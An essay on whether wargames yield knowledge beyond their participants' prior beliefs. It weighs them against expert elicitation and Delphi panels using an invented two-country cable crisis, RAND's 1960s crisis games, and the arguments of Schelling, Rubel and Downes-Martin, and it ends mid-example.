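# Whether wargames tell us more than their players already believed

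## What would it mean for a wargame to tell its players something new?

A wargame is an exercise in which people take roles in a conflict or crisis and their decisions change what happens next. Officers have trained and tested plans this way for centuries. People now also use wargames to simulate natural disasters, assess economic cooperation and study politics, according to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023). Wargames appeal to scholars partly because some events, such as nuclear crises, are rare and hard to observe. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for studying events with either problem.

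People who run wargames often say that play reveals things nobody knew beforehand. Sceptics answer that a game yields only what its players, designers and umpires already knew or believed, and that somebody could have just asked them. The dispute matters because wargames take a good deal of time and money. *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues for the gaming staff of the U.S. Naval War College, allows about nine months from a sponsor's request to the first day of a major game, and two more for the report.

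### What happens in a wargame

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual forces and "whose sequence of events affects and is, in turn, affected by the decisions" of players on opposing sides. The important part is the loop in which players decide, somebody works out what follows, and the players have to decide again in the changed situation. The definition excludes field exercises with real troops and, Rubel adds, computer simulations without human players.

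A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based exercise in which participants respond to a scenario, often as one group with no opposing team. For example, a facilitator describes a flood and asks the people in the room who would do what. In many such exercises, their answers don't change the course of the flood. But usage varies, so the label "tabletop exercise" is a poor guide to whether players' decisions changed anything. Burns and colleagues class one of their own tabletop exercises as a wargame, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* counts even a facilitated seminar as one, provided that players make decisions, meet some friction and have to respond to the consequences.

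Every wargame also needs a control team of non-players, which writes the scenario, adjudicates moves and plays any actor without a team of its own. Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves, by rules, dice or an umpire's judgement. Many games mix rigid adjudication, in which the umpire applies fixed rules and tables, with free adjudication, in which the umpire relies on professional judgement.

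The choice between rigid and free adjudication affects what a game's outcome can show. Rubel gives some weight to the result of a rigidly adjudicated game, to the extent that its rules represent reality well, because nobody steered the game towards that result. In a freely adjudicated game, the umpires may start with the situation the sponsor needs for the next move and choose battle results that would lead to it. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel thinks it cannot show who would win.

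### An invented game, from briefing to report

Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Brell, face each other across a strait, and Arden's foreign ministry sponsors a one-day game. Six officials play Arden's cabinet in one room, six regional specialists play Brell's in another, and a control team of four sits between them.

At the briefing, both teams learn that the undersea cable carrying most of Arden's internet traffic has broken. Arden's players also read that a Brellian survey ship had circled above the cable for two days. Brell's players read that the ship dragged its anchor in a storm, that the captain has not reported it, and that Arden suspects sabotage.

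On the first move Arden sends coastguard boats to the site and hires a repair ship. Brell orders the survey ship home and sends a frigate to escort it. Each team enters its actions, reasons and intended effects on a form called the move sheet. Control compares the two sheets and tells Arden that its boats would have seen the suspect vessel leaving under naval escort.

Arden's players see the escort as an admission of guilt and close their main port to foreign ships. Brell's players, who know of no attack, think the closure is the start of a blockade and send their fleet to sea. Control rules that insurers withdraw cover from every ship in the strait. Play stops with the cable dead and trade halted, an outcome neither team intended.

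In the debrief the teams sit together and explain themselves, and Arden's players hear the full story of the anchor for the first time. An analyst then writes the report from the move sheets, the note-takers' records and the closing discussion. It has five findings:

- The two coastguards have no direct line to each other.
- Insurers stopped trade before either navy did.
- Closing the port locked out the repair ship, which flies a foreign flag.
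- Brell sent a warship within minutes of learning that Arden suspected its survey ship.
- Arden's cabinet took a protective escort for a confession.

### Asking the experts instead

The ministry could have asked the same people its questions without a game. Expert elicitation means asking experts for their judgements through a set procedure, such as a survey, interviews or a Delphi panel. Some procedures produce a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity, such as the number of days until the cable works again.

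In a Delphi panel, experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. For the cable crisis, an organiser might ask a dozen specialists how likely Arden is to close its port within a week. Their first answers range from 10 to 80 per cent, each with reasons, and the organiser sends everyone a summary without names. The specialist who answered 10 per cent had forgotten that Arden closed the port in an earlier dispute, and now gives a higher figure. Another specialist keeps the same estimate and explains why.

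*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes three points at which a Delphi panel can stop: when the answers stop changing, when the panel agrees, or when it has completed a planned number of rounds. Panelists answer anonymously to reduce groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that the spread of answers narrowed from round to round in most of RAND's experiments. But a panel can converge on a mistake, and Sackman, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, so it is not a settled alternative for people who doubt wargames.

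Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, proposed systematically using expert judgement and operational gaming side by side in fields without the exact laws of physics. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, gave a reason why experts might do better in a game. In a passage reprinted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he argued that an intelligent opponent forces a narrow specialist to consider matters they would give less weight when working alone.

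Practitioners use the derisive term BOGSAT, short for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table", for a discussion that is called a game. The glossary *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* defines it more mildly as "assessment through judgment". By Rubel's test, an event whose only data are what participants said was not a wargame, and its results should not be given the same standing as those of a wargame. A BOGSAT is also a rather weak way to elicit judgments, since nothing in it limits the influence of the most senior person at the table.

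The analysis after a real game can turn it into a BOGSAT. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined findings from many games and gave more weight to those that came up most often. It used the comments of senior experts and left out the plans, decisions and adjudicated results. The same senior people tended to attend game after game, so one person's settled opinion could look like a repeated finding.

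### Four things a finding may contain

Some findings restate prior beliefs, meaning what participants would have said about the question if asked before play. Suppose that Arden's ministry had each participant fill in a form that morning, and that three players wrote that the coastguards had no direct line. The game then added little beyond emphasis. The finding about insurers also restates a prior belief, though less obviously. No player had thought of insurers, but the control team member who made the ruling had, and one interview with that person would have produced the same finding.

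The locked-out repair ship is different, because no one person knew both facts behind it. A harbour official knew that a closure order covers every foreign-flagged ship, and a telecoms official knew that the only repair ship within reach was foreign-flagged. Together, these facts imply that the order would keep the repair ship out, and a well-run meeting might have worked that out if somebody had thought to ask. One of Rubel's real cases looks similar. A joint game revealed that none of the American services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault in its scenario. Each service presumably knew its own spending, and the shortfall became clear when one plan had to draw on all of them.

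Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do, or would do in a situation, but cannot report when asked. Brell's naval player wrote on the morning's form that the sensible course was to wait for the captain's account, but then sent the frigate within minutes. Burns and colleagues, following Perla, count it among the distinctive merits of gaming that participants may take actions they would not have anticipated outside the game. But an action in a game is primarily evidence of how people behave in games. Rubel reports that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality, partly because no lives are at stake and partly because they don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. The player's decision to send the frigate so quickly may therefore reflect a naval habit or only the way people play games.

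The remaining case is the escort that Arden's officials mistook for a confession. If each side had been asked alone, Brell's specialists would have called an escort a precaution, and Arden's officials would have had no escort to interpret. The misreading required a move from one room and a reaction from the other, so it came from the interaction between them. The economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him applies most directly here. Even so, a good analyst with both briefing sheets might have foreseen the mistake. Whether a finding goes beyond what experts could have supplied depends partly on how well someone would have questioned them.

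### New to whom, and true or not

Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal aid formally and could not just expect it to arrive. Federal officials presumably knew this already, so the game taught some players something that others knew. A sponsor who knows little about a subject may find everything in a report new even if every player already knew it. Under the strictest standard, a finding must be new to everyone who took part, including the control team.

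Burns and colleagues describe identifying "previously unknown issues" as a value of all wargames, but they don't specify who was unaware of those issues. Their list of data products covers players' backgrounds, moves, deliberations and closing remarks, but not what players expected before play. Without a record of those expectations, the only way to separate what players learned from what they already believed is to rely on memory, and people are poor at recalling their earlier views after a day in a simulated crisis.

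Novelty is also separate from truth. The cable game could have produced findings of every combination:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants believed it before play** | The coastguards have no direct line. | A cable repair takes a week. Everyone assumed so, and control built the timetable on it, but real repairs take a month. |
| **No participant believed it before play** | Closing the port locks out the only repair ship. | Brell's frigates can reach any point in the strait within an hour. Control had put a marker in the wrong place on the map. |

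Practitioners call the misplaced marker a game artifact, a defect in the simulation that distorts cause and effect. Dice can mislead players too. In a board game that a Naval War College class designed, a small Red force battered a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times running. The chance of that is (1/5)⁵, about three in ten thousand. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player protested. Anyone who concluded from that game that small fleets beat large ones would have gained a new belief without good evidence for it.

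Telling true findings from false ones takes evidence from outside the game, so NATO Allied Command Transformation treats insights from games as material for further analysis and warns against using a game alone to predict likely outcomes. Arden's ministry can easily check some findings by reading its own closure order and looking up the repair ship's flag, but it can't learn from any document whether the real government of Brell would send a frigate.

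On the elicitation view, a game's findings restate what its participants already believed or knew. Proponents can grant that games are vivid and instructive and leave sponsors better informed. But they think that asking the same people careful questions would yield the same content at lower cost, and that any remaining surprise may come more from an umpire or a die than from the world. The RAND analyst Robert Levine put a sceptical case of this kind to Schelling. On the interaction view, some findings arise only when separate parties act on and misread one another, so no participant held them beforehand and nobody drafting a questionnaire would have known to ask about them. One can hold this view without thinking such findings are common or always true. Tacit knowledge does not fit neatly into either view, because the players already had it but could not have stated it if asked.

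## Why might a game be only a costly way of asking experts?

Robert Levine had played in at least one of RAND's crisis games. In 1964 he debated the method with Thomas Schelling and with William Jones, who had designed several of the games. Their drafts circulated in RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine later republished the whole exchange, thinking the issues were still relevant, as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

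Levine complained that games rely on "ersatz history". A crisis game needs a future in which the crisis happens, so its designers have to invent one. He worried that players who spend days inside that future start to think it probable, when all anyone has shown is that it is plausible. He also complained of "ersatz people", players who stand in for leaders they don't resemble. He thought these substitutes biased games so much that they were a poor source even of hypotheses. He also expected people to misuse the results, because some reader will probably take a report as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allows it.

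In 1962, RAND staff played SAFE, a two-sided game about planning military forces, six times. RAND's *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compares the ten-year American and Soviet forces invented in those games with the forces the two countries actually built. Unforeseen policy changes and unforeseen technology were among the main reasons for the differences. RAND had played SAFE for orientation, not to forecast, so the differences don't count as failures, but they do show how much an invented future can leave out. Jones replied to Levine that a usable scenario could start from today's newspapers, and that he could think of worse procedures. A survey question such as "Will Arden close its port within a week?" also relies on an invented history, but gives the respondent less of it.

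The complaint about ersatz people has better evidence behind it. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, described three RAND games in which a Blue team played the United States and a Red team played the Soviet Union in an imagined European crisis of the late 1960s. They conceded that Red teams usually cannot reproduce the values and interests of Soviet leaders. Red tended to answer each Blue step with one of about the same size, and it persisted longer than the Soviet Union had in any real crisis. So Blue was partly learning how other analysts imagined Moscow, which RAND could have learned by asking them. Averch and Lavin suggested adding specialists on the Soviet Union to the Red team. A sceptic would ask why RAND shouldn't interview those specialists instead. Schelling's answer was that one person or team cannot misunderstand itself in the way two rivals misunderstand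 each other.

### How beliefs get into a result

A game's scenario can determine much of its result before anyone plays. All three RAND games were set in areas that the United States had publicly committed itself to defend but where it was at a military disadvantage. The designers also assumed that each side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Averch and Lavin reported that the games "consistently suggested" how important it was to be able to expand local forces rapidly, but anyone who read the scenario carefully could have predicted this, because Blue could neither win locally nor abandon the area. Play may have added more on details, such as the need to arrange air defence and reconnaissance quickly.

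*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists the ways each part of a wargame can fail. One failure is a scenario that denies players some realistic options for no reason connected with the game's purpose. Another is a design that supports a predetermined outcome, so that a player who tries hard to win breaks the game.

Players also bring their prior beliefs into a game. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists both ran games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The two groups seem to have acted out their own professions' opinions, but they played different games, so the rules may explain part of the contrast. As evidence that results don't just depend on who plays, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*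 cites a series of American games about Vietnam whose findings stayed much the same as players and designs changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because different officials from one government may share assumptions, and their games would then agree whether or not those assumptions were true.

Players may also hold on to their beliefs when they face an opponent. In *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis*, Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues (1987) reported on two RAND games about whether agreements meant to reassure rivals would help in a crisis. The players "tended to focus on their own beliefs" and ignored evidence about what the other side intended. A sceptic would conclude that interaction added little. But real governments may be just as inattentive, in which case the players' neglect of the evidence was itself a finding.

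A game's rules can produce results that nobody believed beforehand, but this is a weak defense of games. In the RAND games, Red and Blue had no ambassadors or unofficial go-betweens. They could contact each other only by formal notes and a hot line, and control screened every message. A diplomatic note without a military move tended to look weak, while a strongly worded note with a military move looked like readiness to escalate. Averch and Lavin thought these restrictions had contributed to the escalation in their games. They knew that real governments are always in contact, so the escalation didn't simply reflect their own view of diplomacy. It was partly a side effect of having few staff and little time, so although the result was new, it was little evidence about the Soviet Union.

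Players may also learn the rules instead of the subject. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game the U.S. Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off until the computer changed from two-minute to thirty-second turns. He knew this change meant missiles were coming, so he switched the radars on and fired at the missiles.

Umpires' rulings can change the story more directly. In the last of the three RAND games, the control team played a smaller country whose loyalty mattered to both sides. Blue learned that this country had not answered a diplomatic note, while Red learned that it was wavering. Red then told control that it was willing to accept Blue's terms, and control changed the smaller country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Averch and Lavin remark that both teams had drawn wrong inferences, but these were wrong only because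 of what control did afterwards. Someone who read only the outcome might conclude that such crises are hard to stop, even though this one had nearly stopped.

Averch and Lavin at least wrote down what the controllers had done. Weuve and colleagues list undocumented "hand waving" by controllers as a separate failure, because an analyst who doesn't know about a ruling can't allow for it. Open intervention also causes trouble. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise, controllers refloated ships that the opposing team had sunk.

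The analyst then chooses which events to report as insights. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College and one of Weuve's co-authors, estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it immediately. If he is roughly right, the analyst depends on asking players to explain their thinking, which is a form of expert elicitation conducted after a game. Weuve and colleagues also describe sponsors who reject inconvenient conclusions, and others so impatient that the first quick summary becomes the only analysis.

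Levine's worry about misuse applies most at this stage. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) argued that a game can provide evidence against a plan but never for it, because it follows one path through an enormous number of possible decisions. It seems right that a game can't show a plan will work. But a defeat also depends on the game's rules and rulings, so evidence against a plan needs checking too.

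### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Many of these distortions are accidents or compromises, but Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, is more concerned with interference by powerful people. His "witches" are the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead teams, and the sponsor. He once watched a senior leader and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes on a major game while it was under way, over the director's objections. The sponsor lost critical information, and nobody could properly relate events before the changes to events after them. In another game, a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned the event, which seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it.

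Some sponsors want a game to support an answer they have already chosen. Downes-Martin compares their position with that of scientists who commit fraud. These scientists nearly always believe they already know the answer, face career pressure and work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He thinks all three conditions may hold for the people with a stake in any important national-security game. The comparison is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated.

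In 2017 Downes-Martin chaired a working group of seventeen people, mostly experienced wargamers, which produced the report *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). Half the group considered how they would build a game to deceive a decision maker. They suggested choosing players for their known biases, letting the sponsor lead Blue, putting advocates of the new concept on the adjudication team, or leaving cyber attacks out of a game about missile targeting. Each of these could pass for an ordinary design decision, so an outsider would struggle to spot the deception. The group drew on experience and imagination rather than a count of real cases, so its list gives possible methods but doesn't show how often they are used.

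The other half of the group described well-intentioned games, and their list is in some ways more awkward for defenders of gaming. Its features of a good game include both play that is consistent with the decision maker's preconceptions and controversial issues that lead the decision maker to change position. The report advises designers to stay as close to the sponsor's preconceptions as possible without letting them drive the game, but it is hard to see how a designer would reliably do both. The group reached all these conclusions through silent sorting and structured debate, which is closer to expert elicitation than to a wargame.

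Its remedies include an independent board to review the design, and a rule that sponsors may play Red but may not play Blue or adjudicate. Downes-Martin also wants directors to interview the sponsor in person before designing anything, and to ask what the sponsor wants, why, why nobody has already provided it, and when the sponsor will leave the job. He once insisted on such a meeting and heard the sponsor contradict his own staff about the main objective.

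A sponsor can get a convenient answer from a panel of experts too. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) lists as advantages of Delphi that the administrator can choose panelists who are likely to be honest and can exclude extreme answers. An administrator who favours a particular conclusion could use the same powers to protect it. A game with a capable Red team has one safeguard that a questionnaire lacks, because the Red team is trying to make the sponsor's plan fail.

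### When there are few experts to ask

The elicitation view assumes that participants know something worth asking about. Downes-Martin doubts this for new subjects. He cites a finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people in the bottom quarter for competence tend to rate themselves above average. Few people can have expertise in a new weapon or doctrine, so a game about one fills up with players who wrongly think they are experts. In one game, UC-04, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more novel concepts. Such a game shows how novices would struggle with the concept, which may help training planners but reveals little about what skilled users could do.

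He adds that people are bad at predicting their own decisions. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that even introspective people with an incentive to get it right cannot say how they would have behaved with different information. Players in a game about nuclear war have to imagine a situation they have never faced, so their choices are unreliable evidence of what they would really do. Predicting the choices of foreign leaders is harder still, because expatriates may have political agendas and few American citizens both know a foreign culture deeply and can get a security clearance.

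These points count against questionnaires at least as much as against games. A survey respondent has to imagine both the crisis and the decision, while a player at least makes a decision and then deals with its consequences for an afternoon. Downes-Martin himself doesn't recommend going back to surveys. He says people hold games for discovery because asking senior officers wouldn't give them the answer.

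He recommends studying how players interpret information and paying less attention to what they decide. He thinks the most useful result is the gap between what Red intended and what Blue thought Red intended. Blue's players come from the culture they represent, so their misreadings may resemble those of real officials. Red's readings of Blue are suspect unless its players come from Red's culture. By this standard, Arden's mistake about the naval escort in the cable game is better evidence than Brell's alarm about the closed port, because only Arden's players came from the country they played.

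His other remedy is to play the same concepts repeatedly with the same core players. This would give them practice, but they might become expert in the game's rules, like the officer with the radars, and learn less about the weapon or doctrine itself.

### What each method costs

Averch and Lavin judged the cost of their games "moderate" compared with other research methods and with the importance of the subject, but they gave no monetary figure. The other methods they discussed were historical study and scenario writing, so we can't tell from their judgement whether a survey of experts would have been cheaper.

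The recorded labour for each game was three or four staff working for two to four weeks, or six to sixteen working weeks in total. Between five and twelve players also attended part-day sessions spread over two days to two weeks. That is far less than the labour for a major Naval War College game, which takes nine months to prepare, so the complaint that wargames are expensive is too general.

Green and colleagues say that a Delphi panel needs only five to twenty experts, and in 2007 they offered free software for running one. They grant that Delphi can be expensive but say that ordinary meetings are too, and they suggest displaying a running total of everyone's billing rates during meetings. They think modest expertise is enough unless a panel needs famous names to persuade its audience.

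As a rough comparison, suppose a dozen people each spend five four-hour mornings on a game, for a total of 240 hours. If each instead spent two hours answering a Delphi questionnaire over several rounds, the total would be 24 hours. Preparation would add to both figures, probably much more to the game's. On labour alone, the sceptics are very likely right, at least for questions that somebody already knows how to ask.

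### Is asking separately more accurate?

Delphi's lower cost is not much use if its answers are worse. Studies of Delphi mostly compare it with meetings, not wargames, but the comparison is still relevant because wargame teams usually make their decisions in meetings. In RAND's first European game, five-person teams had roughly an hour to agree on plans, and their leaders were reluctant to impose a position. In the second game the teams generally voted, and a member of control had to note the minority views because the moves would not have shown them. A Delphi panel keeps such disagreement in its results.

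In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported ten experiments in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Dalkey noted that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.

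Later research supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Rowe and Wright reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, tied in two and lost in one, but they found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. For *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each method. In a nominal group, people write down estimates alone, discuss them and then estimate again alone. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer.

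Every group estimated ten percentages. For example, the groups were told that 4.1 per cent of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and asked to estimate the share in 2000. The table shows how far the groups were from the right answers on average.

| Method | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

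The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. Only Delphi significantly beat a simple average of the estimates its members had made before interacting. The students had no bosses in the room, and Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. If so, a game team led by an admiral may be a particularly poor way to pool opinions, but their experiment didn't test that.

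The students were most confident in the Delphi answers and least confident in those from meetings, even though they rated the meetings as more cooperative and effective. Graefe and Armstrong say there is no evidence linking satisfaction with a group process to good performance. Sponsors may therefore be mistaken to judge a wargame by how much the players enjoyed it.

This evidence gives Delphi a small advantage over discussion for estimating facts. It doesn't show that Delphi would beat a game at predicting what a rival will do. A panel's quality also still depends on who is asked and how. Dalkey observed that two groups of experts picked at random from the same pool can be expected to give similar answers, but that small advisory groups are "probably never" picked that way. Green and colleagues warn that Delphi will only make a misinformed panel more confident. In one study of economic growth,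 panelists disagreed about whether support for higher education helped, and the organisers should have looked up the research instead of asking for opinions.

Green and colleagues strongly advocate Delphi, so the limits they admit deserve some weight. They say that people are bad at thinking through several rounds of interaction with others, that unaided experts have failed to give valid forecasts of how conflicts will turn out, and that Delphi cannot fix this. Arden's ministry could reasonably use a panel to estimate how long a cable repair takes, but it would have much less reason to trust the panel on what Brell would do after Arden closed the port.

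## What can opposing teams produce that one expert could not list?

Schelling granted much of the sceptics' case in his best-known defence of wargames, the 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises". He wrote that games motivate people, and that players learn the streets of Berlin faster in a game than by studying a map. They can also try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, and mock their own service's doctrine at little risk. Schelling thought these properties important, but he said they gave no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same results.

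Schelling had listed similar benefits in the 1964 exchange that Levine and colleagues republished. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, quotes the passages at length while comparing wargames with the computer models that the U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) relies on. Schelling thought an official bound for Cyprus would learn more from three days in a game about the island than from any briefings or reading programme. He added that games bring a great deal of expertise into one room, where facts and arguments come up that "do not in any way depend on the game". A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that a good seminar would provide the same benefits.

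Schelling's 1987 essay then names one exception, which he called an "impossibility theorem": nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. The argument for games runs roughly as follows:

1. An analyst can examine only the possibilities that come to mind.
2. Some possibilities that matter may never come to mind.
3. Trying harder won't reliably reveal them, because the analyst is still searching the same mind.
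4. An opponent with different aims and information may act on one of them, and the analyst then has to deal with it.

It is hard to dispute that people have blind spots they can't list. How likely an opponent is to expose one is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

### Two rooms with a wall between them

The 1964 exchange contains a different and, I should think to most sceptics, more troublesome argument.

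Schelling said that a game needs at least two separate decision centres. No centre may know another's plans, have all of its background information, or be able to learn directly everything it has decided. Under those conditions people can bluff, dare, reassure and misunderstand one another.

In a contest between opposing teams, actions also serve as messages. In a 1987 essay, Schelling treated the 1962 American blockade of Cuba as President Kennedy's best way to convey his intentions to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The sender doesn't control how the other side reads the message. Schelling compared this problem to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The artist knows where the face is, so he can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the picture to somebody else. For the same reason, a game designer can't judge alone how obvious a clue in the scenario is.

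Schelling (1980) gives an earlier version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a single analyst can work out the best play for both sides, because neither needs the other to understand anything. But two governments in a nuclear crisis also share an interest in surviving it, so they have to find limits that both will recognise, often without talking. Schelling thought nobody could deduce whether they would succeed, any more than one could prove that a joke is funny. "It takes at least two people to test that," he wrote, and two analysts could do it only by becoming the subjects of their own experiment.

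He added that much theorising about limited war seemed to rest on games theorists had played in their own heads. An expert who answers a survey question about how a crisis would unfold also has to imagine both governments, and each imagined government knows exactly what the other means.

Schelling described an experiment by the psychologist Morton Deutsch in which a friendly move failed to reassure. Pairs of people played a game twice, without talking, and each player could choose to cooperate or not. Players who had not cooperated, and then learned that their partner had, tended to conclude that the partner was indifferent or hadn't understood the game, rather than take the move as an offer they could respond to in the second round. That conclusion reinforced their low opinion of the partner's intentions. The misunderstanding required two people, because one had to make the offer for the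 other to misread it. Still, this was a laboratory game with two moves, and Schelling warned readers not to transfer results of this kind directly to real wars.

Separating the teams doesn't guarantee that they will misread each other in realistic ways. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the magazine *Dissent*, objected that the people in Schelling's own experiments were culturally very similar. People with a shared background may take each other's hints easily, so their success is weak evidence that Washington and Moscow could do the same. Two teams of American officials have the same problem, even when they are separated.

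### Surprises that need no opponent

The crisis games of the early 1960s surprised Schelling. He told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was meant to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, because its designers expected the war to go nuclear quickly. After many games, nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters. Control teams fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

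The result was new to Schelling, but his explanation of it fits the elicitation view fairly well. He thought senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in a game, and that they expected the Soviets to be similarly cautious. If so, the games revealed habits and beliefs that the players already had but nobody had thought to ask about.

Another of his examples didn't depend on an enemy. American, British, French and German players tested a procedure under which the allies agreed in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had mainly shifted the allies' argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. This is a useful finding, but someone who had spent years on alliance committees might well have predicted it.

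Schelling's theorem applies to one person's list, and a second person may list different things. Arden's foreign ministry could ask another expert, hire a critic to attack its plan, or run a Delphi panel. The problem of the hidden face also has a simple remedy. A designer can test whether a warning is clear by showing it to five colleagues who haven't seen it before, and none of them has to play an enemy.

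An opponent can force a player to consider what they left out, as Helmer argued. But Rubel told Hanley that this happens only if the umpires don't overlook the omission too. Umpires may overlook it when enforcing the rules would mean restarting the game, a problem that a critic reading the plan at a desk doesn't have.

The argument from two decision centres also does not apply to many events that people call wargames. In a tabletop exercise where one group responds to a flood, there is no other party to misread. The argument applies in part when the control team plays the enemy. The players may misread control's moves, but control has usually seen the players' move sheet, which states their reasons and intended effects. Control can pretend to misunderstand the players, but it must then guess what a real enemy would get wrong, much as an expert would in an interview.

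Opposing teams can't correct a bad starting scenario either. Jones advised designers to begin with today's newspapers, but they still had to guess which current disputes would last. In 1964, he correctly expected the Arab-Israeli conflict to continue in 1970 and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to persist, but these were ordinary expert forecasts, made before anyone played.

### Which unknowns depend on an opponent?

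Rubel reports that Hanley's earlier work sorts problems by "indeterminacy", meaning what people don't know about the starting conditions or the effects of their actions. The examples below come from the invented cable crisis.

| Indeterminacy | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | People know all the elements and can calculate the answer. | How much cable the repair needs, once divers have measured the gap |
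| Statistical | The starting conditions vary, but people know the statistics and the effects of their actions. | Where on the seabed to search for the break |
| Stochastic | People may know the starting conditions, but chance affects the results of their actions. | Whether a patrol boat's radar detects the survey ship |
| Strategic | People know the starting conditions, but the independent choices of two or more players decide the outcome. | Whether Brell sends its fleet after Arden closes the port |
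| Structural | People understand important elements so poorly that they can't put the problem in any of the other forms. | Who, besides the two governments, could stop trade in the strait |

Only strategic indeterminacy involves an opponent by definition. Rubel claims more broadly that war is full of structural indeterminacy and that there are warfare problems "only gaming will illuminate". Yet the cable game's finding about insurers was structural, and one interview would have been enough to get it. Hanley's own argument in 2017 is mostly that games suit strategic and structural problems better than computer simulations do, because a simulation has to treat every unknown as statistical. That may be right, but the sceptics propose questioning experts instead of running a game, and an advantage over simulations doesn't show that games are better than that.

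In principle, an organiser could try to deal with strategic indeterminacy through a questionnaire, asking each side's commanders what they would do in every possible situation and then working out where their answers lead. Hanley considers something similar as a way of putting human decisions into a simulation, and he says it is practical only in a world with few states. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, in which each side has three units and each unit may or may not engage each of the three enemy units. This gives nine possible engagements in each direction, eighteen in all, and therefore 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible states. Recording whether each engagement succeeds raises the number to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

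No commander could fill in that form. An interviewer could ask about a few of the situations instead, but would have to guess which ones the two sides would reach. In a game, the players' choices determine which situations come up, though each play follows only one path.

An outcome can depend on both sides and still be worked out without a game. The mathematical game theory paper *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* includes a case in which each of two sides prefers to match the other, whether in peace or in aggression. Both peace and conflict are then stable. One standard criterion for choosing between them, called risk dominance, selects conflict when the two sides' hostility levels add up to more than a certain threshold. Suppose the threshold is −10 and Arden's hostility is −4. The criterion selects conflict if Brell's hostility is −5, which makes the sum −9, and peace if it is −7,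 which makes the sum −11. Arden's officials can't tell which to expect from their own figure alone, but anybody with both figures can add them up. A game is more useful when nobody can write down beforehand how each side would respond.

### An invented crisis that neither side expects to end in war

Suppose Arden and Brell take turns adopting military precautions, four each, and neither wants a war. A side that mistakes one of the other's precautions for preparation to attack will strike first. This example uses invented numbers and assumes the misreadings are independent.

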